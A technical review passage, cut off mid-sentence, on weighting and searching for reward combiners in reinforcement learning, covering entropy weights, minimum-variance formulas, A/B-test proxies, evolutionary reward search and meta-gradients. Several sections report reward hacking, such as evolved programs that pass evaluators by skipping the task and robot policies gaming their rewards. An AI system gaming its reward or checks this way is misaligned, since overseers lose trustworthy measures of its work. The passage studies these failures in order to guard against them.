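Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set weights from the metric scores alone. They had a language model rate responses on ten safety rules and measured the entropy of each rule's ratings,

$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z),$$

where $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses that receive rating $z$. Entropy is zero when every response gets the same rating and highest when the ratings spread evenly. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate at picking the response that people preferred, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two datasets. ENCORE therefore sets

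$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 2$ by default. A rule that gives one rating to 90% of responses and another to 10% has an entropy of 0.33, and a rule that uses five ratings equally has one of 1.61. With only these two rules, the weights would be 0.66 and 0.34.

On RewardBench's safety tasks, this weighting reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a network that chose weights from the prompt, as in ArmoRM. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, overall accuracy was 83.1% with this weighting and 77.7% with equal weights.

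The correlation between entropy and accuracy may not hold outside safety rules. A broken metric that gives every answer the same score has zero entropy and would receive the largest weight. High entropy can also mean that a metric separates answers finely, which is useful. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge lost information because it used too few values. *ENCORE* proves that a rule that cannot tell good answers from bad ones gets almost no weight in training, but a high-entropy rule can still be informative. Scores from low-entropy rules also tend to vary less, so raising those rules' weights may help partly by making the effective weights more equal. A developer should check the correlation on a few dozen human comparisons before using the method on other metrics.

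### Minimum-variance weights for repeated measures

When several metrics measure the same property, there is an exact answer. Suppose metric $j$ gives $q + e_j$, where $q$ is the true quality and the errors average zero and have covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If the weights $w$ sum to one, the combined score is $q + w^\top e$, so its error variance is $w^\top\Sigma w$. To minimise this while keeping the sum at one, set the derivative of

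$$w^\top\Sigma w - 2\lambda(\mathbf{1}^\top w - 1)$$

to zero, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This gives $\Sigma w = \lambda\mathbf{1}$, and choosing $\lambda$ so that the weights sum to one gives

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

For two metrics with error standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and error correlation $\rho$, the first weight is

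$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

The table uses standard deviations of 1 and 2.

| Error correlation | First weight | Second weight | Error variance | Error variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

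At a correlation of 0.5, the second metric's error is the first metric's error plus independent noise, so the second score adds no information. Above 0.5, the formula gives the second metric a negative weight to cancel part of the shared error. A negative weight is risky in training for the reason given earlier. Restricting the weights to zero or more avoids this and would put all the weight on the first metric.

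In every row, equal weights do worse than the first metric alone, which has an error variance of 1. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from averaging a single-score reward model with a weaker one that scored separate attributes. Using the average to pick the best of many samples gave worse results than using the single-score model alone.

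Estimating $\Sigma$ requires an outside anchor. Afrin and Shihab showed that the noise of a single anchor adds $\tau^2$ to every entry of the estimated matrix. This doesn't change the best weights, because the weights sum to one and the variance of every combination therefore rises by the same $\tau^2$. One anchor is enough for choosing weights, as long as its errors are independent of the metrics' errors. If the anchor overrates long answers, for example, metrics with the same bias will look accurate and receive too much weight.

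The formula assumes that all the metrics rise one for one with the same quality. It does not apply when the metrics measure different properties. In that case, it would give the most weight to whichever property was easiest to measure precisely.

### Why fitted weights can fail in training

Regression measures how metrics and ratings vary together among existing answers, but the developer needs to know how quality changes when training pushes a metric up.

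Suppose three answers have 100, 200 and 300 words and ratings of 4, 6 and 8, because the longer ones cover more of the question. If no metric measures coverage, regression gives length a weight of 2 points per 100 words. A policy can then gain 4 points of reward by adding 200 words of padding.

Suppose that three past training runs raised the average length by 50, 100 and 200 words and changed the average rating by +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. A line through the origin fitted to these changes has a slope of about −0.12 points per 100 words. The weight fitted to the effects of training (changes) is therefore negative, even though the weight fitted to existing answers (levels) is positive.

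The appropriate weight on length can change considerably between datasets. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compares human ratings in two datasets. In the older one, verbosity correlated with helpfulness at 0.26, and each extra point of verbosity went with 0.27 more points of helpfulness. In the newer one, which used stronger models and had answers three times as long, the correlation was 0.06 and the slope 0.10. The prompts and the rating procedure also changed, so the models may not explain all of the difference. Still, weights fitted to the older dataset would have rewarded length too much in the newer one.

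A correction for length can go out of date in the same way. Most of ArmoRM's attribute scores correlated with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, choosing the multiple that made the correlation zero on a reference dataset. The correlation may not stay at zero once training changes the answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that separates length from quality in the reward model. On prompts unlike those used to train the reward model, reinforcement learning with this method lowered quality, as measured by a larger reward model, so length was evidently not the only shortcut.

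### Learning from past experiments

Internet companies face a similar problem when they use A/B tests to judge product changes. The outcome they care about most, the north star, often moves too little to detect, so they use more sensitive proxies such as clicks. They can choose the weights on those proxies by looking at how past experiments moved both the proxies and the north star.

Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, used about 300 experiments on a large recommendation system at Google. The north star was the number of daily active users, averaged over the last week of each 30-day experiment. Let $X_{jm}$ be the percentage change that experiment $j$ caused in metric $m$, and $Y_j$ its long-term effect on the north star. The proxy is a weighted sum,

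$$Z_j(w) = \sum_m w_m X_{jm}, \qquad w_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m w_m = 1,$$

and they judged each set of weights by two quantities:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}\big[|t_j(w)| > c\big], \qquad \text{alignment} = \mathrm{corr}_j\big(Z_j(w),\, Y_j\big).$$

Here $t_j(w)$ is the proxy's change divided by its standard error, and $c$ is the threshold for statistical significance, so sensitivity is the share of experiments in which the proxy changed detectably. Sensitive metrics tended to be poorly aligned, so the researchers divided the range of sensitivity into 14 bands and found the best-aligned weights in each. The results trace a Pareto front, on which no proxy can gain sensitivity without losing alignment. The researchers still had to use judgement to choose a point on the front.

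The team tested the chosen proxy on more than 500 experiments from the following six months. It was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term north star. When the long-term effect was significant, the proxy was also significant 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction in this set, and in other analyses it did so in fewer than 1% of experiments. The method assumes that future experiments resemble past ones, so they refit the weights every five or six months.

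Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, addresses the case in which a company can measure the north star directly, but only with a lot of noise. At Netflix, the north star in one set of tests was plays and the proxy was clicks. The blended score is $a\hat P + (1-a)\hat Y$, where $\hat P$ and $\hat Y$ are the measured effects on the proxy and the north star. The best weights are approximately

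$$w \propto \Big(\Sigma_X + (1+z^2)\frac{2\Omega}{n}\Big)^{-1}\Gamma.$$

$\Sigma_X$ is the covariance of the true effects across experiments, $\Gamma$ is their covariance with the true effect on the north star, $2\Omega/n$ is the measurement noise with $n$ users in each group, and $z$ is the significance threshold for launching a change. With unlimited users, the noise term disappears. All the weight then goes to the north star, because $\Gamma$ is the last column of $\Sigma_X$. With fewer users, the noisier metric loses weight.

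Using the values in Chou's simulation, where the true effects correlate at 0.8, the formula gives the proxy 93% of the weight with 1,000 users per group, 37% with 5,000 and 11% with 20,000. (These are nominal weights. True effects on the proxy vary ten times as much as those on the north star, so even at 11% the proxy has slightly more influence.)

Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 variants. At the median size of about 5 million users per group, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. Below about 2 million, all the weight went to clicks, and at 25 million about 90% went to plays. The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every size. However, that comparison comes from the fitted model, in which the blend is optimal by design, not from new tests.

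Chou's simulations also show why more data can't fix a flawed proxy. When decisions relied only on the proxy, changes with no effect on the north star were approved more often as the number of users grew, because larger samples made it easier to detect real movements in the proxy that were unrelated to the north star.

### What a training team would need

To copy this approach, a training team needs a record of past runs. For each run, it should list how much the average of every metric changed from the starting model, along with the change in the intended property according to human ratings or a reference judge that played no part in training. The team can then fit

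$$\Delta h_j = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta r_{jk} + \text{error},$$

where $\Delta h_j$ is the change in the intended property in run $j$ and $\Delta r_{jk}$ the change in metric $k$. The record must include failed runs. If the team keeps only the successes, a metric that rose just as much in the failures will look better than it is.

The sample size is the number of training runs, regardless of how many answers people rate in each. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent and add much less information than new runs would. Google had hundreds of experiments, and Netflix had 50 variants for only two metrics. A team with ten runs could perhaps estimate two or three weights, so it should first merge metrics that measure the same property.

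The runs must also vary enough to separate the effects of different metrics. If every run that made answers longer also made them more accurate, the team cannot distinguish the effect of length from that of accuracy. The team can vary the weights across short runs that start from the same checkpoint, then check the result on a few full-length runs. Sampling noise can also make the metrics seem more closely related to the ratings than they are, because an unusually good batch of answers raises both. The team can prevent this by measuring the metrics on one set of prompts and the intended property on another. Chou similarly split each experiment's users into two groups to check the relationship between clicks and plays.

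Even then, the weights are fitted to results from earlier rewards. A product team uses its proxy to approve or reject a limited number of changes, whereas reinforcement learning makes thousands of small updates towards whatever increases the reward. A training team should therefore expect its weights to go out of date sooner than Google's and add each new run to the record before refitting.

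## Searching for the combiner by evolution

Weights fitted to past results can fail because training changes the policy's answers. A developer can instead train a policy on each candidate combiner, measure how good each policy is, and build new candidates from the combiners whose policies did best.

### The two-level problem

Let $\phi$ stand for everything adjustable in the combiner, such as its weights and thresholds, and let $R_\phi$ be the resulting combined score. The inner loop runs a training algorithm $A$ on that score and produces a policy $\pi_\phi$. The outer loop looks for

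$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\pi_\phi)\big], \qquad \pi_\phi = A(R_\phi),$$

where $F$ is the outer target, the measure by which the developer compares combiners. The average covers the randomness of training, since two runs with the same combiner can produce different policies.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto set out this problem in 2009, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness its designer judges it by, and argued that the best reward may differ from the fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of reward-search methods, reports that Singh and his colleagues tried every reward on a grid of values for a few features, such as the agent's hunger and thirst. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, describe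 a similar division in nature, where evolution slowly shapes what an animal finds pleasant or painful, while learning quickly changes its behaviour within a lifetime.

An outer target that works for comparing finished policies can be useless for training one. People can rate 500 answers from each finished policy, but not the millions that a policy produces in training. Other targets are too sparse to train on. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, trained simulated two-handed robots on ten tasks. When the only reward was success at the task, the robots succeeded 1.4% of the time on average. With the best rewards from a search that used success as its outer target, they succeeded 91.8% of the time.

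The search optimises the outer target, which is itself an imperfect metric. If that target scores long answers too highly, the search will select combiners that lead to long answers, even if the developer chose the metrics inside the combiner well.

### One generation of the search

An evolutionary search repeats four steps:

1. Propose a population of combiners, at random in the first generation.
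2. Train a new policy on each one, from the same starting point.
3. Score each policy on the outer target.
4. Keep the best combiners and vary them to make the next population.

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, is a popular method for numerical settings. It draws a cloud of candidates around its current best guess. After each generation, it moves that guess towards the candidates that did best and stretches the cloud in the directions that led to improvement. It also widens the cloud when successive moves point the same way and shrinks it when they cancel out. It uses only the order of the scores, so the scale of the outer target makes no difference.

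In this invented example, the combiner has three metrics. The weight on accuracy stays at 1, because multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing in GRPO. The search starts with the other two weights at 0.50 each.

| Candidate | Weight on safety | Weight on brevity | Outer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
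| D | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

The standard version averages the best half of the population, giving better candidates more weight (here 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08). This puts the new centre at 0.66 for safety and 0.35 for brevity. The cloud becomes longer in the direction of more safety and less brevity, so the next six candidates will spread further along that line.

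### What the search costs

For $n$ parameters, the default population in CMA-ES is

$$4 + \lfloor 3 \ln n \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 15 parameters, $3\ln 15$ is 8.1, so the population is 12, and 50 generations need 600 training runs. If one run takes 100 GPU-hours, the search takes 60,000. A developer can train the 12 policies of one generation at the same time, but must finish them before proposing the next 12, so the search still lasts as long as 50 runs in a row.

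In early work on simulated robots, Faust, Francis and Mehta trained up to 1,000 agents per search, 100 at a time, to find weights for the standard reward terms, such as speed and the cost of movement. They called the method in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (2019) evolutionary, but it chose each new set of weights with a statistical model of the results so far. On the hardest task, making a humanoid travel as far as possible, one version did 489% better than tuning the learning algorithm's own settings. The gains on simpler tasks were small. An earlier version of the method, in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), searched for the reward weights first and then the network's shape, because the number of possible settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

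For language models, the obvious savings are fewer parameters and shorter runs. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search over 50 rewards for school mathematics, in five rounds of ten. Each candidate got only 500 steps of GRPO. Short runs favour combiners that help quickly, though, and they can miss a flaw that appears late, such as an exploit that is rare at the start. (Gradient methods, the subject of the next section, avoid a full training run for every candidate.)

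### Evolved reward schedules

A combiner's weights can also change during training, which gives the search more to adjust. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, evolved such schedules for agents in two small grid worlds. The reward was

$$r(t) = r_{\text{task}} + 0.003\,\big[\alpha(t)\,r_{\text{agency}} + \beta(t)\,r_{\text{novelty}} + \gamma(t)\,r_{\text{reactivity}}\big].$$

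The task reward is zero until the agent finishes, and is higher the sooner it finishes. The agency term rewards actions that change the agent's state, the novelty term rewards visiting rarely visited states, and the reactivity term rewards being close to the goal. Each of the three weights is set at five points in training and changes linearly between them, so the search has 15 parameters.

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba compared four algorithms. CMA-ES and xNES both draw candidates from a probability distribution that they adjust during the search. Differential evolution (DE) makes new candidates by adding the difference between two members of the population to the best one, and L-SHADE is a version of DE that tunes its own settings and shrinks its population over time. Each search started with 12 candidates and ran for 15 generations. Every candidate required training a new agent from scratch,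 so CMA-ES took 180 training runs. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A candidate's fitness was its agent's average task reward over 50 episodes, without the three extra terms.

All these runs used random seed 42, which fixes the chance events in training. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then retrained agents on each winning schedule with ten seeds, 42 to 51. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the task reward across those seeds.

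| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 ± 0.135 | 0.871 ± 0.094 |
| CMA-ES schedule | 0.714 ± 0.139 | 0.902 ± 0.105 |
| xNES schedule | 0.672 ± 0.139 | 0.755 ± 0.223 |
| DE schedule | 0.730 ± 0.119 | 0.266 ± 0.408 |
| L-SHADE schedule | 0.744 ± 0.083 | 0.266 ± 0.408 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| The same order reversed | 0 | 0.628 ± 0.407 |

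On DoorKey, all four evolved schedules scored higher than the task reward alone, and L-SHADE did best, with a gain of about 11%. That gain is only about 1.5 standard errors if the seeds are independent, so it could be luck. The hand-designed schedules scored far lower than the task reward alone, probably because the extra terms give reward at every step, and finishing the task ends the episode and cuts that reward off.

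A search that relies on one seed can select schedules that fail on most others. In KeyCorridor, the DE and L-SHADE schedules won their searches on seed 42 but scored zero on seven of the ten seeds in the retest. Seed 42 was almost certainly one of the three successes, because the schedules had already won on it. Without it, their mean would be about 0.20 instead of 0.27.

There is only weak evidence for the study's suggestion that the DE family may suit harder tasks and the CMA-ES family easier ones. On KeyCorridor, every search found its best schedule in the first, random generation, so evolution added nothing. DE and L-SHADE also ended up with equivalent schedules and identical results, probably because both picked the same random candidate. If so, their failures should be counted as one result, which is little evidence about either algorithm.

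### Evolved reward code

A search can change the formula as well as the weights if each candidate is a short program. Random edits usually break a program, so recent methods ask a language model to write and revise the candidates. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, without the existing reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the researchers trained a policy on each. They then showed GPT-4 the best one, with a record of how each term in the reward had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 revisions. In one example, it adjusted a constant, replaced a raw distance with an exponential function of that distance, and added a penalty for spinning too fast. The final reward was a weighted sum, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2.

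Each search ran for five rounds, and the researchers repeated it five times per task, for 400 candidates in all. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. When GPT-4 was given only the task score, without the record of the separate terms, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. A developer with several metrics therefore has a reason to log each one separately during every run.

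Eureka keeps only the best candidate reward from each round. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a population of rewards, divided into 13 groups that mostly evolve separately. GPT-4 either changes one term of a parent reward or combines the best terms of two parents. A new reward survives if its fitness is at least the average of its group.

The outer target in REvolve was human preference. In each of seven generations, ten people each watched 20 pairs of short videos and chose the better behaviour in each pair. An Elo system, as in chess, converted their choices into fitness scores. They also ticked boxes for what they liked or disliked, and GPT-4 used that feedback in its revisions. For the driving task, one generation of 16 policies took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs, so seven generations took about 5,600 GPU-hours and 1,400 human comparisons.

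For the final comparison, Hazra and colleagues recruited new evaluators. On driving, REvolve scored 1575, Eureka with human feedback 1499, the expert-written reward 1397 and a human driver 1586. The 76-point gap between REvolve and Eureka implies that people would prefer REvolve's driving about 61% of the time. REvolve also came first on the two other tasks. They ran each search with only two random seeds.

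Later comparisons disagree about which search method is best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a test of six published methods, in which Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards and nearly every search trained 40 policies. REvolve, using automatic scores instead of human votes, performed best overall, and the others were hard to tell apart. Li, Tan and Wang used MiniMax-M2.7 instead and allowed 128 candidates. In their test, Eureka succeeded 79.2% of the time and REvolve 65.5%. The tasks, models and budgets differed, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

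Li, Tan and Wang's method, ARBO, reached the 91.8% mentioned earlier. In ARBO, a language-model agent decides how to search. It can read every past candidate, training curve and error message, and it keeps notes on what may have gone wrong. In a conventional tree search on seven of the tasks, 77% of the candidates neither improved on the best reward nor appeared in a later prompt, so they did not inform the rest of the search. A fixed rule outside the agent determines when it should refine the best reward and when it should start afresh. On a power-grid task, removing the instruction to start afresh eliminated most of the gain. On traffic signals, where the simulator gives feedback at every step, ARBO did no better than the other methods. Other successors to Eureka include *R^2E* (2026), which gives the language model several specialised roles, and *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves rewards for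 robot navigation in three stages.

Complicated searches often add little. *Bird's-Eye View* tested 30 design choices and found that only four clearly helped, including simple ones such as summarising the feedback. With 80 candidates, a single round without feedback did about as well on average as ten rounds of eight. With 16 candidates, the single round did worst on three of the harder tasks, but using it made little difference on most others. The paper suggests that later rounds bring diminishing returns because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusts their coefficients. A developer who already has a sensible weighted sum may therefore gain little from evolving its code.

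### When the search exploits the outer target

Evolution exploits errors in the outer target just as training exploits errors in the reward. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that discard 88% of a language model's working memory while preserving its performance. Two programs scored 95.6 because they discarded nothing, and the evaluator did not check for this. After the researchers fixed the programs to discard memory, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0.

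Once a candidate exploits a flaw in the metric, selection spreads the exploit. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined searches for programs that schedule database transactions in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. The best evolved program scored 5.06 times as high as the best from independent sampling, but it scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. In the worst run, over a third of all candidates used that exploit. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02.

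Oved and colleagues also found that evolution used about six times as many tokens per candidate as independent sampling. When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution was at most 5% better in 12 of 15 comparisons and 23% to 28% better in the other three, all on one geometry problem. Adjusting for tokens matters less in reward search, where training the policies usually takes far more compute than writing the rewards.

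A robot policy that exploits its reward can look successful if judged only by its score. In the *Bird's-Eye View* tests, nine of 67 learned walking and crawling policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned similar rewards. Another policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters were two of the researchers, but few people would disagree with them about these cases.

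An agent can score nearly as well as a human on a target that looks reasonable and still perform much worse. Hazra and colleagues retrained a driving agent with the REvolve reward in a new environment with heavier traffic. The agent scored 0.68 on their hand-written fitness function, close to a human driver's 0.75, but its drives lasted 135 steps on average, while the human completed all 1,000.

Asking people may help, because they can notice problems that nobody wrote into a formula. Ma and colleagues had people describe in words how a humanoid's running should improve, and GPT-4 revised the reward to match. Most of 20 other users preferred the resulting gait, although it was slower and would have scored lower on a speed-based target. People can also miss problems when they vote, as the A/B tests of GPT-4o showed.

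### Selection bias

Even with a perfect outer target, the winner of a search usually looks better than it is. Each candidate's score contains luck, from the random seed and from the sample of test prompts, and the candidate with the highest score has probably had good luck. Suppose $N$ combiners are all equally good, with a true score of $q$, and luck adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score will on average be

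$$q + c_N\,\sigma,$$

where $c_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If $q$ is 0.60 and $\sigma$ is 0.05, the search will seem to have made progress although there was nothing to find.

| Candidates | $c_N$ | Expected best score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 180 | 2.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 600 | 3.09 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Usually some combiners really are better than others. If their true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, the winner's expected true lead over the average candidate is

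$$\text{true lead} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\text{apparent lead}.$$

With $\tau = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the fraction is 0.26, so about three quarters of the winner's apparent lead is luck. Training each candidate with several seeds and averaging the results reduces the noise, but the same budget then covers fewer candidates. The next table compares two ways to use 600 runs when the average true score is 0.60. It assumes that the developer draws all the candidates at once instead of evolving them.

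| Candidates | Seeds per candidate | Winner's score in the search | Winner's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 120 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

A search that tries a fifth as many combiners finds a slightly better one, with a much less inflated score. The best split depends on how $\tau$ compares with $\sigma$. A developer can estimate $\sigma$ before the search by training five or ten policies on the same combiner.

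Using one fixed seed for every candidate removes luck that affects all candidates equally, but a combiner can still suit that particular seed, as the DE and L-SHADE schedules did. A fixed seed also hides the noise, because repeating a run with the same seed tends to give the same result.

The remedy is to retrain the winner on seeds the search never used and report only those results. The baseline needs the same number of new runs. Ma and colleagues retrained each final reward five times, but the 91.8% for ARBO is the best score the search had found so far on each task, so it is probably somewhat inflated. The other methods had the same number of attempts and the same kind of inflation, and Li and colleagues found that ARBO's candidates were better overall, which selecting the maximum cannot explain. ARBO's advantage over the other methods is therefore more credible than the 91.8% itself.

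Fresh seeds do not expose an exploit, because a program that schedules 3 of 300 transactions will score just as well every time. The developer therefore also needs a held-out outer target, a measure that played no part in the search. New prompts or tasks from the same source show whether the combiner works only on the examples used in the search. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) reports such a check, and scores on a separate test set rose along with the validation scores that guided the search. But if both sets use the same flawed scoring rule, both scores can rise while the intended property does not improve. To detect that, the developer needs a different kind of measurement, such as human ratings when the search used an AI judge.

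The held-out measure stays independent only while nobody uses it to choose a combiner. If a team runs five searches and picks the combiner with the best held-out score, that score has selection bias too, and the team needs new data to estimate how good the combiner is.

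## Learning the combiner by gradient, and choosing between the two

An evolutionary search gets one measurement of the outer target from each complete training run. Gradient methods try to improve the combiner within a single run, and there are two kinds. One works out how a small change to the combiner would have changed the policy and, as a result, the outer target. The other adjusts the weights according to the metrics' own gradients or progress, without using an independent measure of quality.

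### Differentiating through a training step

Suppose one update moves the policy's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, g(\theta,\phi)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $g$ is the policy gradient for the combined score $R_\phi$. The combiner's settings $\phi$ affect the outer target $F$ only through $\theta'$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{d\phi} = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla F(\theta') = \alpha \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla F(\theta').$$

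For a weighted sum this has a simple meaning. Let $c_i$ be the rate at which $F$ rises when training makes answer $i$ more likely. If the update subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, then

$$\frac{dF}{dw_k} = \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_{ik} - \bar r_k)\, c_i ,$$

where $r_{ik}$ is answer $i$'s score on metric $k$. This is $\alpha$ times the covariance between the metric's scores and $c_i$. A metric gains weight if it gives high scores to the answers that the policy should give more often. Here is an invented example with four answers.

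| Answer | $c_i$ | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | +0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

The covariance is +0.25 for accuracy and −0.12 for brevity. If both weights start at 0.50 and the developer moves each by 0.4 times its covariance, they become 0.60 and 0.45. (GRPO's standard deviation also depends on the weights, which adds a term that software for automatic differentiation can handle.)

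The outer target doesn't need to be differentiable, because the developer can score a sample of answers on it and estimate $\nabla F$ with the usual policy-gradient formula. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which tunes the learning algorithm's settings this way, scores the updated policy on a later, independent sample so that luck in the first sample doesn't count as improvement. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) saves work by using the gradient at the old parameters $\theta$, which is accurate if the gradient changes smoothly and the step is small.

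### More than one step

A combiner affects every update in a run. Write $D_t$ for the derivative of the policy's parameters after $t$ steps with respect to $\phi$, and $H_t$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the combined objective. Starting from $D_0 = 0$,

$$D_{t+1} = (I + \alpha H_t)\,D_t + \alpha\,\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial \phi}.$$

The last term is the combiner's direct effect on the current step, and the first carries forward its effects on earlier steps. Computing the gradient through the whole run requires saving the policy's intermediate states. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 50 saved copies would take 800 GB. Developers therefore truncate the calculation to the last few steps, often just one.

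Like the short runs described earlier, truncation favours combiners that help quickly. Suppose a reward for exploring several approaches lowers accuracy for the first 100 updates and raises it afterwards. A five-step calculation near the start includes only the drop in accuracy, so it reduces the reward's weight before the benefit appears.

Implicit differentiation avoids storing the path by looking only at its end. If the policy has converged to $\theta^*$, the gradient of the combined objective $J$ there is zero. It must remain zero when $\phi$ changes slightly and the policy converges again, which gives

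$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = -\left(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J\right)^{-1} \nabla^2_{\theta\phi} J .$$

Suppose a policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, the level of detail in its answers. One metric scores $-(\theta-8)^2/2$ and has weight $w$, and another scores $-(\theta-2)^2/2$ and has weight 1. With $w = 1$, training settles at $\theta^* = 5$. At that point, the weighted sum has a second derivative of −2 and the first metric has a gradient of 3, so raising $w$ initially increases $\theta^*$ at a rate of 3/2 = 1.5. If people prefer a level of 6, the developer should raise $w$, and setting it to 2 would put $\theta^*$ at 6.

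In a language model, the matrix in this formula has billions of rows, so the developer can only approximate the solution. Training also usually stops before it converges. And a policy may have several end points, and then the combiner alone does not determine $\theta^*$. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026), a theoretical treatment of learning reward parameters, deals with this by assuming a local rule that picks one of the optimal solutions.

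### Results with an outer target

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) replaced their earlier exhaustive searches over rewards with gradient ascent. Their agent, a simulated bird looking for worms in three corridors, chose its actions by planning a fixed number of moves ahead. They wanted it to eat as many worms as possible, but the reward it planned with could be different. They differentiated through the planning calculation to estimate how changing the reward would affect the number of worms eaten, and adjusted only the reward.

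The best reward depended on the limits of the agent that used it. A worm was never more than six moves away, so changing the reward gave no benefit when the bird could plan six moves ahead. At every shorter planning depth, the learned reward did better than the designers' own goal, and with a separate adjustable reward for each situation and action, every agent approached the best possible result. The learned reward could also make up for a map that wrongly left out the walls between the corridors, although learning took more than ten times as long.

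Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn by policy gradient. A neural network produced an extra reward at each step. They trained the policy on the game score plus this extra reward, but trained the network only to raise the game score, using the chain rule to differentiate through one policy update. Instead of playing a second episode for each update, they reused the first and corrected for the change in the policy.

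Zheng and colleagues' method beat the baseline on all 15 Atari games they tried, by more than 10% on nine. But they chose the best of up to 24 settings for their own method and left the baseline at its defaults, so selection probably explains some of the gain. A second experiment is more convincing because it involved no tuning for each task. It used five simulated robots that received their reward only every 20 steps. Averaged over ten seeds, the learned reward improved performance on four robots and worsened it on the four-legged Ant. When they trained the policy on the learned reward alone, performance was similar on three robots, worse on one and better on one.

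In both studies a computer could score the outer target at every step, which is rarely possible for the quality of an essay. A recent application, *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026), works on the metrics themselves. It learns how much weight to give each dataset when training a reward model, and tests the result on several validation sets that represent different qualities. Its inner loop trains a small network for 50 steps, which takes far less computation than differentiating through the training of a language model.

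### Weights that adapt without an outside target

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, also start from the two-level problem, but their outer target is the equally weighted sum of the same metrics that they train on. Putting that sum into the one-step chain rule gives each metric an influence

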